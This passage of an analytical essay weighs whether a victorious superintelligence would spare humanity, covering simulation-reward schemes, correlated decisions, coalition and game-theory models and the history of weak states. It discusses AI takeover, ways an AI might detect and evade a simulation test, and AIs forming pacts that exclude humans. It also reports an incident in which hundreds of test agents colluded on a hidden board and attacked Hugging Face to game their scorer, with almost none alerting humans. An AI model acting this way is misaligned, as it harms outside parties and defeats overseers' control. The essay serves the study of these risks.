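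An AI that spares humans may also lose far more than Earth's share of sunlight. It might otherwise turn the whole planet into spacecraft factories, and leaving people alive could delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, a one-second delay loses an average of about 9,500 stars, which is about twenty trillion times as much as Earth's share of sunlight.

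Those three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of everything the AI could reach. Allowing for aliens who might take some of the territory first, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million. He thinks people would readily give up one part in ten million of what they controlled to save those they love. If a successful civilization controls about as much as a successful AI would, and sparing us delays the AI by a full year, that share offsets the AI's loss only if at least one civilization in eleven succeeds. If one in a hundred does, the share has to be about ten times larger. But the AI might lose much less than a year, because it could build its factories on Mars and might want to think for a long time before launching anything it couldn't call back.

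### Whether anyone would pay

The AI also has to believe that the winners would keep the bargain. Once out of danger, they might see better uses for ten planets. Wei Dai argued in the comments that nothing anyone does today could bind them, just as an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend a future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Wei Dai doubted this, because people who wanted to fill the universe with as much value as possible would regard even that fraction as a great loss.

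A promise can be enough even if the AI doubts it. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that simulators would keep the promise, the ten-planet reward is worth five planets to it, and the threshold for *s* rises from 1/11 to 1/6. Only some people have to give planets. For nobody to do so, everyone would have to agree that no planets should go to this purpose, or nobody could be free to use their own share as they liked. Either future would be quite unlike the one most people hope for.

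Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, raised a more basic difficulty about *p*. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success might mean that a fifth of civilizations like ours succeed, or might be unsure whether nearly all or nearly none do. Soares thinks the second is closer to the truth. If so, an AI that has taken over and can see how unprepared its makers were should conclude that almost no civilizations like theirs succeeded, and so almost nobody exists to reward it.

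He put this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps splitting into branches with different outcomes. Suppose we would have won only if 75 quantum coin flips had all gone differently. The winning branches would then have a combined weight of one in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 38 billion trillion. He roughly estimated that even if the winners offered all their matter in trade, it wouldn't be enough to get the losers a single star.

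Matolcsi thinks this counts too few of the civilizations that might give up resources to save us. He would count how often civilizations roughly like ours succeed, including ones that split off two hundred years ago, because small accidents over that long could change who was born and who governed. Soares accepted in the comments that the odds improve the earlier the split. But civilizations that split off earlier would have many more doomed populations to choose from, and less reason to choose us. Ryan Greenblatt was more hopeful. He guessed that species that evolved naturally control perhaps half of all resources, and that many would give up some of theirs to prevent exterminations, partly because they would want others to do the same for them. He thought a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep it from killing us.

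Soares had objected that simulators couldn't know which civilizations had really failed, so they would waste most of their effort on AIs that never existed. Matolcsi later convinced him that this doesn't matter as long as a real AI can't tell whether it is simulated. Soares still thinks the scheme amounts to an AI selling its makers to aliens. The aliens might have their own plans for us, so he expects any future we got this way to be "weird rather than nice".

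A victorious AI might also run its own simulations, in which nobody rewards mercy, to reassure its earlier self. Bushnaq pointed out that if AIs usually win, they have far more resources for this than the human winners do. But these simulations would not change the decision of an AI that compares expected rewards. It gets the same in them whether it spares humans or destroys them, so they reduce both sides of the condition equally. To change the result, the victorious AI would have to reward AIs for destroying humans. Matolcsi doubts that it could offer a larger reward than the humans do, since an AI that values every planet equally has no reason to give up several planets to save one.

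### Whether the AI could tell

The test only works on an AI that can't rule out being in a simulation, and critics think an AI could soon do so. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, so an AI could test this by setting itself problems whose answers are easy to check but take enormous computation to find. It could also watch how a whole economy responds to its trades, which would be hard to fake without simulating billions of human minds.

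Such tests would work better against people using today's computers than against a civilization that controls galaxies. The AI wouldn't know how much computing power existed outside its world, or even whether the same physics applied there. Its simulators could alter what its instruments showed and perhaps what it thought. Matolcsi suggests that, in the worst case, they could use real planets with biological people and a false sky.

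In Matolcsi's proposal, a simulated AI also loses the reward if it starts testing whether its world is real before it has bound itself to spare humans. This requires a period in which the AI is clever enough to bind itself and all its successors permanently, but not yet clever enough to tell that it is in a simulation. It isn't clear that there would be such a period. Making a promise that will hold through a billion years of self-improvement is close to the problem that the AI's makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let the AI take as long as it needed, but it would have to solve the problem without becoming much more intelligent.

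Even an AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation might expect its simulators to want something other than kindness to humans, which is the problem of rival demands again. Soares sees no particular reason why simulators would reward such kindness. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of humans have an obvious reason to simulate this moment in history, and that an AI could find evidence of what humans wanted by reading what they have written about the idea. This makes human simulators more likely than an arbitrary alternative, although a victorious AI's descendants might be just as curious about their own origins.

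Offering a reward also differs from making a threat. An agent known to give in to threats invites more of them, so a capable AI might refuse on principle to give in. Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem by ensuring that every simulated AI, including one that fails, is better off than if nobody had created it. A plan to create copies of an AI only to punish the disobedient ones would be a threat, and Matolcsi and his critics agree that nobody should try it.

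Matolcsi concedes that this protection may not hold while the AI is still fighting for control, because a small increase in its chance of winning would be worth more to it than any planets it lost for killing people. It might therefore use weapons of mass destruction to take over and then be merciful to the survivors.

### Correlated decisions

Other writers think an agent could have a reason to help the weak even if nobody is testing it, because its choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) begins with a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people, who can't communicate, each choose between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking the money. But if everyone gives, each player gets $38, compared with $5 if everyone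 takes.

Now suppose the players know that they reason in very similar ways. A player who decides to give then has evidence that the others will give too. If choosing to give raises each of the other nineteen players' probability of giving by *x*, the player expects an extra $38 × *x*, so giving is better once *x* is more than about 13%. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Many decision theorists reject it and hold that only the effects of an action should count.

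Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe, or many universes, so large that it contains many agents who think alike but will never meet. Suppose each can either produce *a* units of what it values itself, or produce *b* units of value for each of *k* others chosen at random. If they all make the same choice, each agent that helps can expect to receive help from *k* others on average. Helping is therefore better if

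k × b > a.

If a superintelligence could get 1 unit of value from using Earth's resources, but leaving them alone would give 3 units to one distant agent that cares about humans, it should leave them alone. It expects agents elsewhere to make similar sacrifices for what it values, although it never learns whether they do.

This would give even the strongest agent in a region a reason for restraint, whereas the insurance argument fails for an agent that knows it has no superior. However powerful a superintelligence is, there may be places it can never reach where it would like certain things to happen. In Oesterheld's argument, the agents a superintelligence helps can also be too weak to help it back, as long as its decision to help them is correlated with the decisions of others who can help it.

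But the superintelligence has to care about what happens in those distant places. One that wanted only to protect its own computers, or to make paperclips in this galaxy, would have nothing to gain. Its choices must also be correlated with those of agents whose goals differ, since agents that share its goals would pursue them anyway. Oesterheld's calculation assumes perfect correlation, which he admits is unrealistic. He also thinks the idea matters little among people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. A superintelligence could likewise predict what humans will do without using its own decision as evidence, so any reason it had to spare us would come from its similarity to other superintelligences.

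Those other superintelligences would have to want humans spared more than they want anything else the same resources could provide. If nine in ten of them cared about art or mathematics and one in ten about living creatures, a superintelligence trying to please them might turn Earth into a museum instead of sparing humans.

Soares has argued at length against some people's assumption that agents who reason in this way are generally kind to each other. Such an agent cooperates because, and only when, doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would take advantage of a machine that cooperated whatever happened. He thinks humans would be in that machine's position if they released an AI without being able to tell whether it would keep a bargain. Their decision to release the AI would not depend on whether it would treat them well, so it would have nothing to gain by doing so. People who understood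 an AI's mind well enough to make the decision depend on this could probably build a friendly one instead.

This is a strong objection to the idea that the weak could get good treatment merely by trusting a sophisticated agent. But someone else might still buy that treatment for them, so the argument in the comments on Matolcsi's post turned to how many such buyers there were. Soares doubts that they would buy us even one star system, because they would have so many other uses for their resources. Critics of his argument reply that an AI is still somewhat likely to use a tiny share of its resources, perhaps between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living humans want. Even a trillionth of the reachable universe would contain a great many planets.

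### Dividing the gains between unequal parties

Agents who agree to help one another still have to decide how much each should get. Oesterheld considers giving everyone's goals equal weight, with each measured from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best). He rejects this because some parties would lose by taking part. A millionaire who made such an agreement with a beggar would spend half her money on what the beggar wanted and get little back, so she would refuse. A superintelligence would have the same reason to refuse equal terms with humans.

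He proposes instead that the agreement should benefit everyone equally, measured from what each would have had without it. Suppose a strong agent controls 1,000 units of resources and a weak one controls 1. Without an agreement, the strong agent takes everything, leaving them with 1,001 and 0. If cooperation would raise the total to 1,011, they have 10 extra units to divide. Equal gains would give the strong agent 1,006 and the weak one 5.

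Oesterheld suggests, though, that gains should perhaps be proportional to the resources each party contributes, so that those who contribute more have enough reason to join. The weak agent's gain then falls from 5 units to about 0.01. Under either rule, the starting point includes the strong agent's power to take everything. If cooperation produced no more than the 1,001 units the strong agent could seize, there would be no gain to divide and the weak agent would get nothing.

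An agreement made before anyone knew who would be strong could be far more generous. Oesterheld gives the example of two agents who will each control a distant machine that makes cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Both machines will make the same flavour, but nobody yet knows which. Each agent will be able to send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other.

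Before they know the flavour, their best plan is to send all the cake to whoever prefers it. That agent gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 units to it, and the other gets none, so each expects 2.2 units. If both kept their own cake, each would expect only 1.5. But once they learn that the flavour is vanilla, the agent that prefers strawberry will get nothing under the plan, and could have 1 unit by keeping its cake. Oesterheld thinks they should commit to the plan in advance and follow it even after they learn who has lost, which decision theorists call being updateless.

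Finding out that one is a superintelligence among humans is like finding out the flavour. An agent that didn't know whether it would be strong or weak might well choose a rule that protected the weak, and an updateless agent would keep to that rule after finding out. Most real agents, though, begin reasoning with some idea of who they are. By the time an AI can consider such a plan, it may already know that it is stronger than its makers, and then it has no selfish reason to bind itself to what it would have chosen earlier. A superintelligence could take the same view as Anthony DiGiovanni, who said in the same discussion that he cared only about the real world and saw no reason to act as though he cared about worlds that might have existed but don't.

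### Norms that distant agents might share

Bargains of this kind require an agent to guess what very many strangers want. Some writers think it would be easier to look for norms that almost any thoughtful agent would accept. Two civilizations could each work through the arguments for a norm, including the argument that others who considered it would support it, and follow the norm if they found the arguments sound. They wouldn't need to simulate each other.

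The most promising candidates are norms about boundaries, such as the walls of a cell, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Many kinds of agent have an inside they want to protect, so many would support a rule against crossing someone's boundary without consent. Such a rule would forbid a powerful civilization from entering a weaker one's territory uninvited. That is close to a baseline right, and it doesn't require deciding what would make each being's life go well.

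Defenders of this view don't expect AI systems to discover such norms and obey them automatically, because people have had thousands of years to think about morality and still treat one another badly. Developers could instead build in a motive to obey them. Turchin describes Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal, which would give an AI the goal of following the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere. Humans would then rely on AIs they knew nothing about to have better intentions than the one they had built.

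Norms also need not favour everyone equally. Agents choosing norms have more reason to consider the wishes of the powerful, who can do more for them, so a norm that protected only civilizations above a certain strength might attract enough support. Defenders of protection for everyone can answer that most existing species want to survive and would not agree to a rule that permitted their destruction. But the agents shaping the norms would include AIs that had already destroyed their makers, and those AIs also want to survive.

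## Pacts among several powerful agents

Several superintelligences on Earth could watch each other and negotiate, whereas civilizations that never meet can only guess at one another's norms. If none of the superintelligences could defeat all the others, each would want rules that protected it from the rest, and those rules might also protect humans.

One advocate of rights for all minds has argued that humans could rely on such pacts. A superintelligence that destroyed every rival still couldn't count on staying alone. Aliens might arrive, someone might accidentally restart an old backup, or two copies of the AI might diverge after failing to synchronise. A stray copy would know that the original would destroy it if it were discovered, so it might build more AIs to oppose the original. A superintelligence that foresees this will expect to live among peers and will care about its reputation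 with them. It might have to live with that reputation for billions of years, so it has less reason than a short-lived human to ruin it for a quick gain. If a reckless AI attacked humans anyway, the other AIs would see a threat to themselves and help the humans. The advocate acknowledged that AIs might instead unite against humans if humans gave them a common grievance by enslaving them.

The same writer has since given up this optimism. They now believe people must stop research on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) or, failing that, use such AI to prevent anyone from ever using it again.

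The argument from reputation has a gap. An AI's treatment of humans is evidence of how it will treat other AIs only if it puts them in the same category as humans. People don't refuse to do business with a farmer because he slaughters pigs. Similarly, an AI could destroy humanity and still have an excellent reputation among other AIs if it kept its promises to them, so humans' safety depends on whether the pact includes them.

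### Which coalitions last

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) with dictatorships in mind, where no court enforces deals within the ruling circle. Egorov and Sonin list palace coups and the breakdown of the supporting coalition among the internal threats to such regimes in their survey of recent research, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026).

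In a simple version of the model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. Any group with more than half of a coalition's power can expel the other members, who lose everything and never return. The remaining members share the spoils in proportion to their power. Each agent therefore wants to be in the final coalition, with partners who have as little power as possible.

A coalition lasts if no smaller group inside it could expel the rest and would itself last. Because this rule refers to itself, we apply it to the smallest coalitions first. A single agent always lasts. In a pair, the stronger agent has more than half the power and expels the weaker, so a pair lasts only if its members are exactly equal. Once we know which pairs last, we can test groups of three, and so on.

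| Powers of the agents | Power needed to expel the rest | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | more than 6 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 10 | more than 11 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 0.1 | more than 6.05 | 3, 4 and 5 |

Three agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 stay together, even though any two could expel the third. After an expulsion, the stronger of the remaining two would expel the other. So the agent with 3 won't join either of the others in expelling the third, and the agent with 4 won't join the agent with 5.

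If an agent with a power of 10 joins, the three weaker agents together have 12 of the 22 units. They expel the strongest because they know that they can coexist afterwards. It can't save itself by offering one or two of them an alliance, because it would hold more than half the alliance's power and they would expect it to expel them. In this model, it is therefore dangerous to be somewhat stronger than everyone else, but not to be much stronger, since an agent with a power above 12 could expel the other three by itself.

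If the fourth agent has a power of 0.1 instead, its position is roughly that of humans among superintelligences. The other three have 12 of the 12.1 units and don't need it to keep the peace among themselves, so they expel it. They gain very little, as the share of the agent with 5 rises only from 41.3% to 41.7%, but in the model any gain is enough reason to expel it.

A very weak agent can survive if the strong ones need it to balance each other. Suppose the powers are 4, 4.05 and 0.1. Neither strong agent has more than half the total. If they expelled the weak agent, the one with 4.05 would then expel the one with 4, so the one with 4 wants the weak agent to stay. But small changes in power can remove this protection. If both strong agents had exactly 4, they could expel the weak one and live together. If the stronger had 4.2, it could expel both the others. For humans to be protected this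 way, they would have to be powerful enough to make up the difference between two superintelligences, which is less likely the wider the capability gap between humans and AIs.

Some people hope to create such a balance deliberately by playing AIs against each other. Critics compare this to a tribe trying to set two industrial nations against each other when both have come to colonise its land. The nations may hate one another more than they hate the tribe, but they talk more often and understand each other better, so they see through the scheme and settle matters between themselves. Others reply that colonial powers mostly competed, and that some Native American peoples fared much better than others partly because of the allies they chose. This shows that alliances with the strong can help the weak, although faring better than other colonised peoples is a low standard.

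#### The assumptions behind these results

The most important assumption is that agents can't make binding promises. If the agents with power 4 and 5 could, they would expel the agent with power 3 and divide its share. The weakest agent survives only because the agent with power 4 wouldn't be safe alone with the agent with power 5.

Superintelligences might be much better than dictators at making binding agreements. Some critics expect that the AIs could inspect each other's code, or hand their resources to a jointly built successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. Humans couldn't safely join the agreement if they couldn't tell what such a successor would do, and the AIs would have no reason to help them join, since they would have to give each new member a share. Distrust among the strong is one of the few things that protect weaker agents in the model, and more reliable agreements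 among the AIs would then remove it.

Making it harder to expel members doesn't always protect the weak either. Suppose the agents again have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, but expelling anyone now requires more than two thirds of the total. The agents with 4 and 5 have 75% between them, so they can expel the agent with 3. Afterwards the agent with 5 has only 56% of the remaining power and can't expel the agent with 4. The agent with 4 therefore no longer needs to keep the weakest agent in the pact for its own safety, as it did when a bare majority was enough.

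The model also holds each agent's power constant. If the agent with 5 grew to 7.5 while the others stayed the same, it could expel both. A pact among AIs that were still improving might last only until one became powerful enough to expel the others.

Finally, the model assumes that agents lose nothing by expelling another. The agent with power 0.1 has about 0.8% of the total, so if expelling it destroyed 1% of what the others owned, they would be better off leaving it alone. Questioning this assumption offers humans more hope, but an agent with little worth taking may also have little power to do damage.

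### Why a line above humans might move

Defenders of including the weak have an argument that doesn't depend on the weak having any power. They argue that if AIs agreed to protect only agents above the human level, the strongest members could later raise that line to exclude some of the others, so each member should insist on a rule that protects all agents. This is the same worry as in the insurance argument, except that here the stronger agents are already part of the pact.

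In the coalition model, this reasoning works for seven agents with nearly equal powers of 1.00, 1.01 and so on up to 1.06. All seven stay together because no group of four, five or six would last. But if the group lost one agent, three of the remaining six could combine just over half the remaining power and expel the other three. Members who fear being expelled next therefore have a good reason to protect the seventh.

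If humans with a power of 0.01 join the seven AIs, however, the AIs can expel them and be as stable as before, because losing humans doesn't upset the balance of power as losing a near-equal does. Excluding humans could endanger any of the AIs only by changing what they expect of each other.

Thomas Schelling studied how such expectations form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Its only special advantage was that each person could expect the other to think of it too, which made it a focal point.

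Schelling thought that limits in war often work this way. Enemies can stop at a river, or avoid using poison gas altogether, more easily than they can keep to an agreed amount of gas, because using slightly more than any given amount seems hardly different. The same reasoning counts against a line at some level of intelligence. If AIs protected everyone at least twice as capable as a human, it would be hard to say why the figure shouldn't be three times, or ten.

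But a line between different kinds of agent can also be clear. AIs might protect all AIs, everyone who can make and keep an agreement, or everyone who signed the original pact. None of these rules naturally leads to a later one that excludes more agents. A rule protecting every sentient being has a less clear boundary, since people disagree about whether insects are sentient and would probably disagree about simple programs. Schelling's account therefore supports simple rules, including ones that leave many agents unprotected.

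Some optimists think human welfare might itself become a focal point. AIs with unrelated goals would have little in common, but all those that cared about humans even slightly would share that concern and could form the largest coalition around it. This would work only if enough powerful AIs already cared about humans. Our protection would then depend partly on their good will, although a focal point could make a small amount of good will more effective.

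### Coordinating against the strongest

Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) is closer to the situation defenders of a pact have in mind. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens to stay in power. He can mistreat one group and leave the other alone. A challenge to him succeeds only if both groups take part.

Suppose the ruler takes 3 units from group B, and each group loses 1 unit if it joins a challenge. Group B can't succeed alone. Group A has lost nothing, so if it considers only the current round, it will stand aside. But suppose B would respond by never helping A, so the ruler could take 3 units from A in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses have a present value of 27 units, so A should give up 1 unit now to help B. The same is true whenever A's discount factor is at least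 0.25.

This is only one possible equilibrium. In another, the ruler exploits B forever while A does nothing. Even citizens who want to defend each other must agree on what counts as a violation, because a group that challenges the ruler alone will fail and be worse off for trying. Weingast argued that constitutions and pacts between elites can solve this problem by giving citizens a focal point, so that everyone knows which acts should set off resistance.

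Rulers can benefit from such limits too. *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) centers on whether supporters can trust a new leader. A leader who could cheat his followers one at a time would struggle to recruit any. He does better if they can meet, learn about each other's treatment, and remove him together if he cheats one of them. The strongest AI in a group might accept limits on its own power for this reason. But the arrangement gives a leader no reason to treat anyone well except the followers whose help he needs.

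The analogy has the same weakness if the strongest AI is the ruler, the other AIs are group A and humans are group B. The other AIs could agree to unite against any AI that attacks humans, which would keep humans safe without their contributing anything. But in Weingast's model, A defends B because it will need B's help later, and the AIs wouldn't need help from humans. They could instead agree to unite when any AI is attacked, and avoid the burden of defending humans.

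The other AIs could still have a selfish reason to defend humans from attack. An AI that seized the energy and factories humans control might become too strong for the rest to stop if it attacked them next. That risk would also give each AI a reason to seize those resources first.

### What happened to weak states

States have faced this problem for centuries, since they differ greatly in strength and no world government protects them. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) used statistics to study when states cease to exist, including by conquest and occupation. She points out in her later book, *State Death*, that about half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist.

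In the 2004 study, a state's power was only weakly related to its survival, but buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will conquer the buffer and gain strength and a strategic advantage. Both might prefer to leave it alone, but neither can credibly promise to do so.

If two rivals each have a power of 50 and the state between them has 10, a rival that absorbs this buffer leads by 60 to 50, which is enough to destroy the other in the coalition model. Waiting is therefore dangerous for both. They could instead divide the buffer equally, leaving each with 55. Strong agents can thus make a pact to divide a weak one, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland in three stages between 1772 and 1795, until nothing was left of it.

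Humans would be in a buffer state's position if several AIs wanted the resources humans held, even if none of the AIs were hostile to humans. Each AI would only need to fear what another might do with Earth's resources.

Yet Fazal also found that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. Since then, many small states have survived even though a larger neighbour could have conquered them. This is the best evidence here that strong parties can let weak ones survive for a long time. The question is why these states survived, and whether the same reasons would apply to superintelligences.

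In *State Death*, Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and imposed on others. If she is right, norms can protect the weak, but this one had the most powerful state behind it. The publisher's description of the book warns of what could follow if American power or preferences changed. A similar norm among AIs might depend on the strongest AI wanting it, and that AI would need protection least.

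Other causes could have produced the same decline. Nuclear weapons made wars between the great powers far more dangerous, including wars that might begin with the invasion of a small ally. Occupying a hostile population became harder, and trade let rich states buy what they once had to conquer. Some of these causes give humans more reason for hope than others. Fear of a devastating war might restrain AIs that could destroy each other. The difficulty of occupation would matter less to an AI that could easily control people or had no need to keep them alive.

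The norm may also be weaker than the fall in state deaths suggests. According to *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained far more common than scholars had thought. A similar rule for humans would keep them in existence while AIs gradually took most of what humans had.

Another problem is deciding who counts as a state. The usual lists include only places with a minimum population and some diplomatic recognition. Douglas Lemke's recent book also covers groups that hold territory without recognition, such as Somaliland, and rebels who can keep a government out. The political scientist Gleditsch, who reviewed the book, reports that these groups differ from recognised states but that many theories about why states emerge and die also apply to them. In one chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest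 and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke tests the strong claim that the norm itself made state death rarer after 1945, and asks how it bears on groups outside the usual lists.

Recognition matters for the analogy because existing states grant it to others, and a rule that protects recognized states is little evidence of how those denied recognition would be treated. Weak states have also had advantages that humans might lack. They had the same legal status as strong states, could vote and complain in the same institutions, and were governed by people of the same species as their potential conquerors.

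### AI agents acting together

AI agents have already organised against an outsider. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer-hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

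Most of the agents wanted information that would help them fool the automated system scoring their tasks. The agents weren't trying to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted such information and 21 wanted to help peers, strengthen the group or return favours. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. The investigators saw hardly any explicit trades and didn't notice agents trying to profit from the others' work without contributing.

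These agents also developed rules for dealing with each other. They set up mailboxes that others copied, claimed ownership of shared equipment, and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to prevent clashes. The rules once protected an outsider. An agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents, and many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

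This counts somewhat against the hope that a community of AIs would restrain its reckless members on our behalf. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans to what the others were doing, and none of those agents did.

The incident is still a poor test of whether rival superintelligences would make a pact. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single model, and almost all of them wanted to defeat the same scoring system, so they had little to disagree about. One researcher pointed out that the agents had received some training in working with other agents. Their cooperation looks more like similar agents making similar choices than like rivals bargaining over how to divide the world. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on another AI model to read most of the transcripts, and they didn't check in detail how it classified the agents'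 motives. The incident was also an attack on a company's computers, in which no agent had to decide whether a weaker being should have rights.

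## Repeated dealings and the power to retaliate

In a pact among AIs, humans depend on other agents to defend them. They would be safer if they could punish a violation themselves, even if only by refusing to cooperate again. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that threat can be enough, and the earlier condition for restraint extends to any payoffs. Let T be the payoff from betraying a partner who cooperates, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the fallback payoff and δ the discount factor. Against a partner who plays grim, cooperating is worth R / (1 − δ) in total and betrayal is worth T + δP / (1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good if

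δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If T is 5 and R is 3, as before, and a growing capability gap raises the strong agent's P from 1 to 2.5, that agent's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. When P is 2.9 the threshold is 0.95, and when P is 3 the agent cannot meet it.

Cooperation lasts only if each party's discount factor meets its own threshold. Suppose the strong agent's fallback payoff is 2.5 and the weak agent's is 0, because it would not survive a breakdown. The weak agent then needs a discount factor of only 0.4, while the strong one needs 0.8. If both have a discount factor of 0.7, the strong agent defects even though the weak agent wants to keep cooperating.

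### Doing damage

A weak agent may be able to sabotage the strong agent as well as withdraw. If the strong agent would get 3 per period after cooperation breaks down, sabotage that destroys 1 unit of that lowers its fallback payoff to 2 and the threshold to 0.67. Destroying 2 units brings the threshold back to 0.5.

The strong agent can plan its betrayal to prevent this retaliation. If its first strike has a 90% chance of ending the weak agent's ability to fight, the threat of 2 units of sabotage lowers the strong agent's expected fallback payoff by only 0.2, and the threshold is 0.91. Deterrence therefore depends on what the weak agent could still do after a surprise attack timed by the strong agent.

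A single act of retaliation could also deter an attack. Suppose a superintelligence could permanently increase its income by a millionth by taking everything humans have. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should leave them alone if they could respond in the next period by destroying about 11 millionths of its income for one period. With a discount factor of 0.999, they would have to destroy about a thousandth. Patience makes the weak less safe here, because a patient agent values a permanent gain more and will accept a larger one-time loss to get it.

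The threat to strike back must also be credible. A strong agent can undermine it by leaving the weak just enough that they would rather surrender than die retaliating. Their ability to do damage would then protect them from destruction, but not from losing most of what they have.

### When one side has too much to begin with

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied repeated cooperation between people with different incomes and abilities. In each round of their game, players receive an income and decide how much of it to put into a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity, and the players share the result equally. They proved that full cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if everyone playing grim is one, so we can apply the condition above to each player in turn.

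Suppose two players have 100 tokens of income between them and a productivity of 1.6 each. If both contribute everything, each gets 80. With equal incomes, a player who contributes nothing gets 90 at first and 50 after cooperation ends, so the threshold is 0.25. A player with an income of 75 gets 95 at first by contributing nothing and 75 afterwards, so its threshold is 0.75. A player with an income of 80 does as well alone as under full cooperation, so the poorer player cannot keep it cooperating.

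The picture changes if productivity differs too. The researchers ran five versions of the game with people, and their condition gives these thresholds:

| Version | Incomes | Productivities | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal incomes | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| More productive player is richer | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
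| Less productive player is richer | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | none is enough |

In the last version, the richer player would get 72.5 from full cooperation and 75 from none. In the fourth, inequality makes cooperation slightly easier than full equality does. The richer player gets most of its own contribution back, so it gains little by withholding it.

In the experiment, 436 people recruited online played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. From round 20 on, each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another. As predicted, pairs did best when the more productive player was also the richer one, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive player was richer. In the successful pairs, most of the richer players contributed the same share of their income as their partners did, although this meant giving three times as many tokens. Richer players who were less productive often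 matched only the number of tokens their partners gave.

This result may not apply to a superintelligence, even though one would probably be both richer and more productive than humans. Hauser and colleagues also proved that cooperation always becomes impossible once one player's share of the income is large enough. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the limit is about 93%, and a superintelligence could easily exceed that. Players in the game also had to divide the pot equally, whereas a superintelligence could keep whatever it produced.

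A capability gap can also destroy cooperation by making the weak agent's help less valuable. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, modelled pairs in which each player can pay *c* to help the other. Help from the stronger player is worth (1 + α)*b* and help from the weaker is worth (1 − α)*b*, where α measures the gap. Players either never help or use tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Tit for tat is stable only if the chance of meeting again is greater than

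*c* / ((1 − α)*b*).

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.4, that chance must be above 0.4 when the players are equal and above 0.8 when α is 0.5. Once α reaches 0.6, the weak player's help is worth no more to the strong player than what the strong player gives up in the exchange, so cooperation is impossible however often they meet. In these examples, the strong player's fallback payoff is zero. A superintelligence could both need human help less and have a higher fallback payoff, and each would make cooperation harder to sustain.

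Laboratory studies that Colnaghi and colleagues review fit this pattern. People with less to gain from cooperation are more tempted to defect, and in repeated games those with more to gain are more likely to start cooperating. The evidence on power in general is more mixed. For example, unequal power to punish increased cooperation in a modified prisoner's dilemma.

### Stable terms that leave the weak almost nothing

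All these thresholds assume that the terms are fixed, but a weak agent can sometimes keep a strong one cooperating by accepting less. Suppose both agents have a discount factor of 0.7, and the fallback payoff is 3 for the strong agent and 0 for the weak one. If each gets 3 from cooperation, the strong agent will break it off. But if the weak agent hands over 1 unit per period, the strong agent gets 4 and the weak one gets 2. If betrayal is still worth 5 to either of them, the threshold is 0.5 for the strong agent and 0.6 for the weak one. Both are below 0.7, so both agents keep cooperating.

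This fails if the strong agent's fallback payoff is high enough. If that payoff were 4.5, the strong agent would need at least 4.65 of the 6 units per period to keep cooperating. That would leave the weak agent with at most 1.35, and with less than 1.5 it would do better to betray the strong agent. No division would then keep both cooperating.

If the agents are more patient, the folk theorem allows stable terms that are much worse for the weak agent. Suppose mutual raiding gives the strong agent 2.5 and the weak agent 0. The strong agent could raid in nineteen of every twenty periods while the weak agent never fights back. The strong agent would then average 4.9 per period and the weak agent 0.15.

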